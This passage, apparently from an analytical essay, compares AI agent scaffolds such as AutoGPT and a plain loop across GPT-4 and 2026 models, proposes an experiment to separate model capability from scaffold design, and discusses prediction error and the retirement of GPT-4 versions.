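| | AutoGPT as of 2023 | Plain loop | Scaffold of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 of 2023 | About 5% on GAIA | Time horizon of 3.5 minutes | Unknown |
| Model of 2026 | Unknown | Time horizon of about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | Compiler project and other single cases |

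The experiment needs the plain loop because moving from AutoGPT to a 2026 scaffold both removes parts that may have done harm and adds parts that may help. Comparing the plain loop with AutoGPT would measure the effect of the removed parts, and comparing it with the newer scaffold would measure the effect of the added ones. The tasks would have to range in length from minutes to days, so that neither model solves nearly all of them or almost none. They should also be new, because older tests and their answers may be in recent models' training data. Each agent would have to attempt every task several times, and the experimenters would have to record cost as well as success.

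If a 2026 model did nearly as well in AutoGPT as in the plain loop, that would strongly support the view that AutoGPT was held back by its model. If the newer model also got stuck in AutoGPT, the hand-built parts would look like a real obstacle. The episode has so far illustrated that part of Sutton's pattern least. If GPT-4 could do hours of work in a modern scaffold, the third premise would be false.

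Statistics can't reliably predict the scores of untested combinations of model and scaffold. Bulut tried to predict 36 real combinations from other runs and was off by 7.4 percentage points on average. Using the same model's average score in other scaffolds gave an error of 7.2 points. In simulated data, the error grew to 14 or 15 points when a particular model and scaffold suited each other unusually well or badly. GPT-4 in Claude Code would probably be such a pair, since the scaffold's instructions alone could take up much of an 8,000-token context window.

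The experiment has also become harder to run. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which AutoGPT's first users had, on March 26, 2026. It scheduled the June 2023 version's shutdown for October 23, and has since removed GPT-4 from the standard API. OpenAI sometimes arranges dedicated access to retired models, so a well-funded group might still be able to run the experiment. GPT-4o could be a substitute, but its remaining versions are due to shut down on January 14, 2027. Open models don't disappear this way, but Vicuna, the 2023 open model that Yang and colleagues tried in an AutoGPT-style loop, completed no tasks.
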